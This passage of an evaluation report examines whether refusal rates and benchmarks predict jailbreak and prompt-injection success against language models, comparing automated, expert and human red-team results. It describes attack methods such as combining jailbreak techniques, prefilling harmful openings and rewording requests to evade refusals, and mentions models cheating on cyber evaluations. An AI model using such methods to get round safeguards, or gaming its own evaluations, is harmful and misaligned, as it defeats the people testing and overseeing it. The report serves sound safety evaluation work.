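When the attacker and target have equal scores (a gap of zero), the ASR is about 31%. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results fairly well for closed Google and OpenAI models excluded from the fit.

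Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores implied, probably because of their safety training, and the team excluded them from the median. A buyer who estimated risk from capability alone would have overestimated it for these models, so the gap can't replace testing a particular model. The study also doesn't show that capability itself protects a model, because more capable models are often newer and may have had better safety training.

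Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teams will become less effective as models improve. They treated a human as an attacker that scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and did not test any people. A fixed score doesn't capture how humans learn from one request to the next and invent new kinds of attack.

### When attackers improve

A validation study compares a proxy with the attackers available at the time. If stronger attackers appear later, the true ASR rises even though the model and its proxy score stay the same. The median formula gives a rough estimate of how much ASR could rise for two targets scoring 70% and 80% on MMLU-Pro.

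| Attacker's score | ASR against the 70% target | ASR against the 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 20% | 9% |
| 80% | 54% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 65% |

A developer with a 10% limit on ASR would have approved the second target when the best attacker scored 62%. Against the strongest attacker in the table, the same model's ASR is more than six times that limit.

The order of the two targets stays the same here because the calculation uses one curve for both. Rankings may therefore remain accurate after estimates of the ASR no longer are, but they can also change because real targets have different curves. New attack methods have a similar effect. In the same study, the more successful methods shifted the curve, so an attacker could break a target further above its own level. If attackers become strong enough to break every model on nearly every request, the reference test can no longer rank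 the models.

Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model is released. For a proxy, that means running the new attacker on some of the models from the original validation study and refitting the relationship. Running the new attacker only on the latest model, as Franco did with Claude Fable 5.1, can't show whether the model is weaker or the attacker is stronger.

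## Do automated tests predict what human experts can extract?

In a safety test, human experts find attacks and, if they know the subject, judge whether the model's answers would help someone do harm. A program that tries many jailbreaks may predict how well experts find attacks, but it can't test whether the answers would work in practice.

### FAR.AI's random and expert-guided attacks

The research organisation FAR.AI compared random search with expert choice in its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026. It collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

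A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination succeeded on at least four of the eight, FAR.AI tried it on 24 others. It then used all 72 requests only for combinations that passed this second round. FAR.AI also sent all 360 requests without any disguise, ten times each.

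| Model | Direct requests answered at least once in ten tries | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

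The expert assembled half as many combinations as random search did, so the counts understate the difference between them. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks, a factor of 12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, a factor of 26. Random search correctly ranked Grok 4.5 as the more vulnerable model but greatly underestimated how often the expert's combinations would work.

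The cost estimates also depend on the method used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain. A second estimate, in the leaderboard report, counts near-identical jailbreaks as one discovery and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. This estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains where random search succeeded. Both methods assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

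#### The correlation of 0.93

FAR.AI also compared the average attack success rate (ASR) per attempt for random and expert-guided attacks in each domain. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations of model and domain. FAR.AI concludes that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

The 95% interval would run from 0.72 to 0.98 if the ten points were independent, but the points come from only two models. Much of the correlation could come from the same model being weaker on both tests. If both tests ranked every domain of one model above every domain of the other, but ordered the domains within each model at random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76.

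The design also limited what the expert could find. The red-teamer chose from the same 67 techniques as the random search, spread the choices evenly over the same 23 core strategies, and used the same 500 combinations against every model. The expert could not invent a new kind of attack or react to a model's replies, so the high correlation doesn't show that random search would predict the results of experts who can do these things.

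#### Models with no universal jailbreaks

If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the 95% upper limit on the share that work is about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 300,000 working combinations out of 100 million.

Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but FAR.AI's automated judge may also have missed some successes. In its validation sample, it missed a third of the successful biology answers. If it did so everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be credited with only about 48 successes, fewer than the 54 required. The judge must miss a smaller share on some attacks, because ten expert-guided combinations passed the biology test on the earlier Grok 4.3. The protection also seems partly real, since the two companies' systems blocked at least 80% of direct biology requests before the model wrote anything.

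#### Direct requests as a predictor

Direct requests were enough to identify Grok 4.5 as the weakest model, but not to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered one of the 360 requests. Yet the expert's combinations included 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Direct requests were also a poor guide to Grok's weakest domain. Grok answered no direct chemistry requests, but chemistry was the least expensive domain to break on FAR.AI's second cost estimate. It answered one direct biology request, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology. Across the five domains, the rank correlation between direct failures and ease of breaking is 0, although the four domains other than chemistry are in the same order on both measures.

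### Human red teams and automated attackers

In 2024, people were much better than published automated attacks at breaking defended models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 harmful requests. Experienced red-teamers had up to 30 minutes per request, and if an attempt failed, one or two others could start afresh. For three of the defences, the team also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any succeeded. The table uses the figures that *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces for those three. For the fourth defence, Cygnet, the automated result comes from its developers' tests.

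| Defence | How it works | Automated attacks, share of requests | Human red team, share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnet | Changes internal activations | 0% | 70.4% |
| RR | Changes internal activations | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains against disturbed activations | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Trains on the model's answers | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The automated attacks and the red team ranked RR, LAT and DERTA in the same order. But the automated attacks succeeded on similar numbers of requests against RR and LAT, 20 and 24 respectively, while the red team's success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT than against RR. Cygnet looked safer than RR in the automated tests but less safe against the red team, though Li and colleagues warn against comparing Cygnet's two figures directly because the tests differed. Four defences are too few to show how well automated attacks rank defences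 in general, but a developer could not have estimated the human success rate from the automated one.

Some of the gap may come from the number of turns in each attack rather than from human skill. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while the automated attacks had only one. An automated attacker that could hold a conversation might have come closer to the human results.

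Human and automated results were much closer in a later comparison on prompt injections, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025). People collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios, and an automated search succeeded in 69%. The best individual reached only 75%, and the other two people who tried every scenario did worse than the search. The human total combines attempts by up to several hundred people per scenario, while the search had one run. Several runs would probably have done better.

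#### OpenAI's automated attacker

By 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that outperformed people on one set of prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that produced the human data. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. To succeed, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and usually also keep the user from noticing. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

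*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to attack other models and tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the human result with a single attack and did much better when it could test its attacks on the target.

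The 13% may be lower than the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. The announcement calls the figures shares of scenarios, but the paper describes them as average success rates. In the original competition, 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded across all 13 models, so the 13% could be a rate per attack. The share of scenarios broken by the whole group would then be higher, as it was for Nasr and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that their model does not cover.

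The comparison covers only one target, so it can't show whether the automated attacker ranks models as people would. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the automated attacker's prompt injections. When it replayed the competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6, none succeeded, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. The automated attacker still succeeded on just under 4% of attempts. Neither result predicts how well new human attacks would work, because the replayed attacks targeted older models and GPT-5.6 had trained against the automated attacker.

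#### Measuring expert time

Even when experts can jailbreak every model, they can rank models by how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did for one released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies said the time required rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

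The time a jailbreak takes and the success rate can rank defences differently. Li and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks took an average of 17.3 minutes against LAT and 13.9 against RR, although people succeeded on more requests against LAT. Those averages leave out failed attempts, so a defence that stops the harder attacks can appear quicker to break.

Capability benchmarks are a poor substitute for either measure. Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, so capability explains about a tenth of the variation. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak relationship. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most differences in robustness to the effort companies put into their defences. This fits with what Panfilov and colleagues found, that several early Llama models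 resisted attacks better than expected from their capability scores.

### Benchmark scores beside human findings

Some models have both a benchmark or automated result and a human one, though the conditions rarely match.

| Model | Benchmark or automated result | Human result | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% of answers to direct requests were harmless | No universal jailbreak in about 74 hours, but ten smaller breaks | The direct requests covered 16 policy areas, the human test only cybersecurity |
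| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations | A universal cyber jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI updated its safeguards between the tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 out of 1 on HarmBench | 8.5% of prompt-injection attempts succeeded, the highest of 13 models | HarmBench tests harmful requests, not prompt injection |

The GPT-5.5 results may not show that the automated test failed, even though it found no jailbreak and human experts did. AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI tested the model about two months later and found no jailbreak with either random combinations or the expert's combinations. The updates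 may have blocked the AISI attack, or FAR.AI's fixed techniques may not have included anything like it.

Benchmark scores for earlier models also broadly agree with FAR.AI's expert-guided results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests on which safer models score higher. GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 and Grok 4 scored 0.40. FAR.AI's expert tested newer models and found no universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's, 231 for Google's and 385 for Grok.

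With four developers, a random order would agree this well one time in twelve. The expert also tested different models from those in the benchmark, so the agreement may reflect how much each company invests in safeguards. A buyer could use the benchmark as a rough guide to a company, but not to tell whether a new model's safeguards had become weaker. The choice of benchmark also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the four on AnthropicRedTeam, another test in the same list.

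### Would the answers help someone do harm?

FAR.AI did not test whether the answers it counted as successes were correct or useful. Subject experts reviewed half of its requests, but red-teamers without that expertise labelled the answers it used to check its judge. For technical requests, the red-teamers asked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, so a specific but wrong recipe could count as a success.

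Experts can also disagree about which requests are dangerous. FAR.AI's reviewers largely agreed on biology and cybersecurity but less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures and materials often have ordinary uses in industry or teaching.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to recover biological knowledge that training was meant to remove from a model. Their red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the team removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. On 43 questions, the red-teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The team graded the answers from the human attacks by hand because its usual automated judge could not assess technical biology.

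An attack can also make an answer less useful, as Souly and colleagues found with Dolphin and GPT-4o. FAR.AI cites newer research in which this loss of usefulness disappears as models become more capable. A count of successful jailbreaks may therefore overstate the danger from weaker models more than from stronger ones.

#### A controlled trial in biology

A controlled trial measures more directly how much an AI model helps people, by comparing the work of a group with access to the model to that of a group without it. In one trial, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

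Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical difference depends on how well the internet group did. If 20% of that group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 1.175, or a 54% success rate. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would have been about 20%.

AISI scores protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means an essential part is missing. It checked the scale by carrying out some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, so its scores rest on more than a judge's opinion. But the trial measured whether people could write a feasible protocol, and someone who has one may still be unable to carry it out.

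Benchmark scores point in the same direction as the trial. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models released by October 2025 scored up to 60% higher (about 61%). But AISI also found that models able to retrieve the right genetic sequences for plasmids (small rings of DNA) still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. A high score on questions can therefore overstate how much a model helps with a long task.

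#### Cybersecurity and refusal rates

In cybersecurity, a program can often check whether an attack works, but the result still depends on how the test is set up. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that giving models more compute changed their measured capability. A score can therefore be too high if a model passes by cheating, or too low if the test stops the model early.

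A refusal rate can miss help that a model gives in pieces that are each permitted, as in Trajectory Labs' ten breaks of Claude Fable 5.1. Neither FAR.AI's leaderboard nor AISI's biology trial compares refusal rates with measured help. A refusal rate measures how willing a model is to answer, and a capability benchmark measures how much it knows. A user gets dangerous help only if the model has the knowledge and provides it. To find out whether the two scores together predict real help, researchers would have to repeat a trial like AISI's on several models with their safeguards on, and each model would provide only one data point.

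## Why do the studies disagree?

Beyer and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the direct failure rate and the success of six attacks, while Ma and colleagues concluded that direct requests don't predict resistance to attack. The two sets of data are more similar than these conclusions suggest. Over the 21 models that Ma and colleagues attacked with GCG, the rank correlation is about 0.90. It falls to about zero only when fixed templates replace GCG and the comparison is limited to five mathematics merges, which all have fairly low direct failure rates.

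### Range restriction

A correlation tends to be weaker when the models in the sample differ less from each other, an effect called range restriction. Suppose that attack success rate (ASR) rises linearly with the direct failure rate, and that models scatter around the line by about 10 points. The trend is easy to see if direct failure rates run from 2% to 70%, but the scatter hides most of it if they run from 2% to 14%.

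Let *r* be the correlation in the wide sample, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the proxy scores in the narrow sample divided by that in the wide one. Then

narrow correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

For a correlation of 0.90 and a spread that shrinks to a quarter, this gives

(0.90 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.0625) = 0.225/0.491 = 0.46.

The models are now too similar for the proxy to separate them well, although the proxy itself is no worse than before. The formula assumes a linear relationship with even scatter around the line, so it applies only roughly to rank correlations.

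The five merges fit this explanation fairly well. Direct failure rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points among the 21 models and 5 points among the five merges, so *u* is about 0.23 and the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.43. The actual rank correlation among the five is 0.56 with GCG's success rate and 0.03 with the template attack's. Range restriction could therefore explain the fall from 0.90 to about 0.5, and the change of attack could explain the rest. But five models are too few to measure either effect reliably. The formula is less accurate for the eight Qwen and Llama models without uncensored merges, where it predicts about 0.6 and the actual correlation is 0.85.

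Mixing very different models raises the correlation. If it is 0.46 among similar models, quadrupling the spread raises it to 0.90. Beyer and colleagues tested such a mixture, in which at least seven of the 24 public models had special training against attacks, while the attacks succeeded against some others on nearly every request. Their correlation of 0.94 is relevant to a buyer whose candidates vary that much. They did not report the correlation among models with direct failure rates below 5%, so nobody knows how far it would fall.

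Later results show how the fall might look. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent eight small models 520 harmful requests, first without a jailbreak and then with six fixed ones. "Think" marks a model that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Direct failure rate | ASR per attempt, six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
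| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 0.2% | 15.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | 2.7% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.2% | 64.6% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think | 25.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 45.2% | 78.3% |

The rank correlation is about 0.90 over all eight models, 0.81 over the six safest on direct requests and 0.32 over the four safest. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, but the direct test would have given little help to a buyer comparing those four.

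Results from samples this small can also differ by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents and found a rank correlation of −0.64 over seven models but +0.02 over 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Scores crowded near zero

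In the table above, the four safest models failed on about zero, one, one and five of the 520 direct requests, so the order of the top three depends on a single answer. More requests can solve this crowding, but range restriction would remain a problem even if the researchers knew each model's exact failure rate.

Beyer and colleagues saw this effect when they used fewer than 50 requests. Crowding could explain why a study with a short list of requests finds no predictive value, but it doesn't explain the result for the five merges. Ma and colleagues sent each model 400 requests, so Gemma's 2% and Phi-4-mini's 14% mean about 8 and 56 failures, a difference far too large to be chance.

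The problem is worse for current commercial models. Three of the models FAR.AI tested each answered at most one of its 360 direct requests, so the direct test could not have ranked those three, regardless of the attack results.

### Overlap between the proxy and the attacks

A proxy will agree better with a reference test that resembles it. Beyer and colleagues used the same 300 requests and two judges in both tests. If a model tends to answer questions about fraud, or a judge tends to misread its style, both results go up. But Ma and colleagues also used one set of requests and one pair of judges for their GCG comparison, so this overlap can't explain much of the difference between the studies.

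The breadth of the attacks may better explain the disagreement. The reference test with the 0.94 correlation combined six attacks, whereas the template attack used only six prompts, one of which was the plain request. When Ma and colleagues scored the six prompts separately on a Qwen merge, two succeeded on 74% and 62% of requests and the other four on at most 14%. A model's score on this attack may therefore depend mostly on how it handles two templates. A broad set of attacks averages out such peculiarities, so its ranking of models should be closer to that of any general measure of safety. Beyer and colleagues could test this by correlating the direct failure rate with each of their six attacks separately.

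More direct evidence that shared methods make tests agree comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, using the same scoring format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models about twice as strongly as measuring the same thing did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis reduced scoring format to whether a language model graded the benchmark, measuring the same thing no longer predicted agreement. This is a correlation among existing benchmarks, which differ in other ways too, but it is a good reason to use a different judge for the reference test.

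Desai and colleagues also found that refusal benchmarks often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. So two studies that measure "refusal" with different lists of requests may be validating different proxies.

### Reference tests that nearly every model fails

Researchers can't reliably rank models with an attack that nearly always succeeds against all of them. Suppose the models' true attack success rates (ASRs) are spread evenly between 95% and 100%, and a researcher measures each model on 50 requests. Even a perfect proxy would correlate with the measured ASRs at only about 0.55, because the sampling error is larger than the real differences between models.

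The jailbreak results from Shah and colleagues' work on consistency training show the likely effect of having little variation in adaptive attack success rates (ASRs). Before training, the adaptive attacker succeeded on at least 88% of requests against each of the five models, and the rank correlation between fixed and adaptive ASRs was about −0.05. For the ten defended versions, whose adaptive ASRs varied much more, the correlation was about 0.75. Training also changed the models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and five models is a very small sample.

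A reference test can also be too easy. When Wang, Han and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request. With three templates, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation between jailbreak safety and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, rose from 0.50 to 0.72 (adjusted for general knowledge). This comparison is the closest to a direct test of whether an easy reference test weakens the correlation, although the extra templates also made the attack broader.

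Neither problem explains the zero correlation for the five merges, whose attack success rates under the template attack ranged from 14% to 70%. If an attack breaks every model, the evaluator can lower the attack budget or record how many attempts each success took.

### Safety training that shapes only the first words

The causes so far concern the design of the studies, but Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) propose one inside the models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

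A model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Training can bring a model's direct failure rate close to zero just by making it less likely to start a harmful answer, without making it less likely to continue one. Suppose two models both start a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, but once started, the first continues 90% of the time and the second 10%. Their direct failure rates are 0.09% and 0.01%, which no ordinary refusal test could tell apart. An attack that reliably produces the harmful opening would succeed 90% of the time against the first model and 10% against the second.

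As evidence, Qi and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they supplied a refusal as the opening, the share of harmful answers from the version of Llama 2 without safety training fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The two versions' next-token probabilities also differed much more in the first few positions of a harmful answer than later on. When they supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained version continued harmfully 51.5% of the time.

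If the theory is right, training a model to recover after a harmful start should also protect it against other attacks. The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First five tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| GCG, two sets of requests | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, two sets of requests | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

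The original model already failed on 1.5% or fewer of direct requests, so a refusal test could hardly have detected this improvement. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a similar result for three newer models. Its training method suppressed harmful text between positions 20 and 100 of the answer about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models also resisted supplied openings better.

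*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the theory. It found that a model's internal signals of harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, but are visible mainly when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A model may therefore detect harm throughout an answer without acting on it.

Shallow training explains well why direct failure rates are so much lower than ASRs. It explains a change in *ranking* only if the depth of training varies between models in a way that doesn't follow their direct failure rates. Ma and colleagues cite the theory but did not measure depth in their models, so applying it to Gemma is an inference. If differences in depth matter most, supplying the opening words should rank models better than direct requests do, because it bypasses the shallow layer. In the study by Beyer and colleagues, it ranked them worse, which counts against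 shallow training as the main explanation.

### Training against the metric

Once developers train a model to do well on a proxy, its score can improve for several reasons. The model may have become harder to attack, as when recovery training also reduced GCG's success. It may have learned to refuse requests worded like the test while remaining just as easy to attack. Or the test items may have leaked into the training data, in which case the score is weak evidence even of how the model handles other plain requests.

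*Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that the harmful requests in two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain obvious trigger wording. Removing that wording while keeping the harmful aim raised the average ASR across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. The models' low failure rates therefore depended heavily on wording, but the result doesn't establish that developers trained on these sets, because the rewriting is itself a form of jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues took their 300 requests from AdvBench. If developers have since trained their models to refuse that style of request, the 0.94 from older models may no longer hold, though nobody has repeated the study on new ones.

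Leaks of test prompts into training data are easier to measure. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked its safety-training data against three tests and found 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, including 185 exact copies, but only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts. The paper removed the overlapping prompts before reporting results. Without that step, a model that had learned to refuse all 196 BeaverTails prompts and failed on 10% of the rest would have had a reported failure rate of 8% instead of 10%, enough to change its rank among models with similar scores.

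An evaluator can tell these cases apart by testing the model before and after training on several sets of requests.

| Kind of improvement | Published requests | New requests, similar wording | Reworded requests | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer successes |
| Narrow | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Little change | Little change |
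| Leaked items | Fewer failures | Little change | Little change | Little change |

A safety score can also improve because of how the judge assigns it. Ma and colleagues investigated why adding mathematical skill seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer on direct requests, and found that most of the improvement came from how the judges had scored requests about copyright.

### General capability as a common cause

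Two safety tests can agree because both reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with scores on various safety benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks largely measured capability. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for a benchmark meant to measure alignment with human preferences and 0.82 for one made up of adversarially chosen language questions.

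On three sets of fixed jailbreaks, by contrast, the correlations between capability and safety were −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43, so more capable models were slightly easier to break. Later studies found the opposite or almost no relationship. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were harder to break. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation between knowledge and jailbreak safety of +0.08 over 21 models and +0.34 over 41, though the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The relationship seems to depend on the attacks and the models sampled.

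Capability is therefore a poor explanation for the correlation of 0.94. If *P* is the proxy, *R* the reference test and *C* capability, the correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is

(*r*(*PR*) − *r*(*PC*) × *r*(*RC*)) / √((1 − *r*(*PC*)²)(1 − *r*(*RC*)²)).

Even if capability had a correlation of 0.6 with both tests, adjusting for it would lower the correlation between them only from 0.94 to 0.91. The same adjustment would lower a correlation of 0.46 to 0.16, so capability could matter much more in a sample of models that all look safe.

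The developer may be a more important common cause. Wang, Han and colleagues studied seven developers with at least three models each and found that, after adjusting for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly 57% of the differences in jailbreak-safety rank. If a model's refusal rate partly reflects who developed it, refusal rates could rank models well across developers but poorly within one.

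### A study that would separate the causes

Desai and colleagues took their approach from psychology, where researchers measure several traits, using the same set of methods for each. A safety study could cross its conditions in the same way, testing every model with several lists of requests, several families of attack and at least two judges. Each possible cause of disagreement would then produce a different pattern in the results.

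| Cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Range restriction | The correlation falls among safe-looking models by about as much as the formula predicts |
| Crowding near zero | It recovers when each model gets 3,000 direct requests instead of 300 |
| Overlap | It falls when the attacks use different requests and a different judge |
| Reference test too strong | It recovers with a smaller attack budget |
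| Shallow training | The models that the direct test ranks too high are the ones that continue most often after a supplied opening |
| Training against the metric | New or reworded requests predict ASR better than published ones |
| Capability or developer | It falls after adjustment for capability, or within each company's models |

The study would need many safe-looking models. If the true correlation among them were 0.46, twenty independent models would typically give a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.75, and forty would narrow it to 0.17 to 0.67. The sample should span many developers and include some weak models for comparison. At six days per model on one H100, the attacks used by Beyer and colleagues would take about 300 days of processor time for fifty small models, or ten days on thirty processors. The same team could check for range restriction without new attacks by recomputing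 its correlation using only the models that failed on fewer than 5% of direct requests.

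## When is a cheap metric good enough?

Every proxy is sometimes wrong, so whether to rely on one should depend on the consequences of its mistakes. If a developer uses refusal rates to choose five of twenty checkpoints for a red team to attack, a mistake may keep the red team from seeing the best checkpoint. Attackers may be the first to discover a mistake if the developer releases a model because of its refusal rate.

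| Decision | The mistake that matters most | Evidence needed to rely on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding obvious failures | Reporting a failure that isn't one | People confirm a sample of the flagged answers |
| Ranking training checkpoints | Discarding the most robust checkpoint | The proxy ranked earlier checkpoints from the same kind of training as an adaptive attack did |
| Choosing what to attack first | Dropping an attack that would have worked | The full test finds little in a random sample of what the screen dropped |
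| Comparing vendors | Buying the weaker of two similar products | The proxy ranks products with similar scores correctly, with their real safeguards on |
| Monitoring for regressions | Missing an update that made attacks easier | Changes in the proxy predicted changes in attack results for past updates, including harmful ones |
| Approving a high-risk release | Approving a model that attackers can break | Adaptive attacks and expert elicitation on that model, since a proxy can justify only a rejection |

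### Screening, ranking and monitoring

A screen for obvious failures needs little validation, because someone can read the flagged answers. Using a screen to choose what to attack first is also fairly safe if the screen is loose. In the search behind FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, the two screens required success on only half of the requests. If results on different requests were independent, a combination that barely met the definition of a universal jailbreak would pass both screens about 97% of the time. The first screen used only a ninth of the requests, so FAR.AI saved most of the work with little risk of missing a universal jailbreak.

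For checkpoints, the best evidence is Beyer and colleagues' result for one training method on one small model. A developer using another method should attack several of its own checkpoints to see whether the proxy ranks them correctly, and should always attack the finalists.

A buyer needs more than a high correlation across all models, because serious candidates tend to have similar scores. Direct requests can rule out the worst products, as they did with Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's tests, but the buyer needs attack results to choose among the rest.

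Regressions are hard to detect when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,680 requests per version for an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A steady refusal rate can also hide a regression that appears only under attack, as it could have after some of the merge repairs that Ma and colleagues tested.

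### Why a bad score can settle what a good score can't

One attack that works reliably disproves the claim that a model's safeguards stop skilled attackers, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because another attack might still work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper limit.

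FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this asymmetry. To meet it, a model must not reliably give dangerous help when someone uses a readily discoverable combination of known techniques. The standard covers the same threats as the leaderboard. FAR.AI took most of the techniques from public sources, and several companies already defend against them. A model that fails therefore has weaker safeguards than its developer could have built with published methods.

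A model that passes FAR.AI's standard may still be easy to break in other ways, because the standard omits other kinds of harm and all adaptive attacks. One omitted attack is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an already published automated technique that, according to UK AISI, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Judge errors are also less likely to overturn a failing result than a passing one. A universal jailbreak needs 54 successes in 72 requests. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless answers in chemistry, its worst domain, a rate that would produce only about five false successes in 72 requests. Unless such errors cluster on one technique, they can't create a false universal jailbreak. The judge missed harmful answers far more often, and those misses could easily hide a real universal jailbreak.

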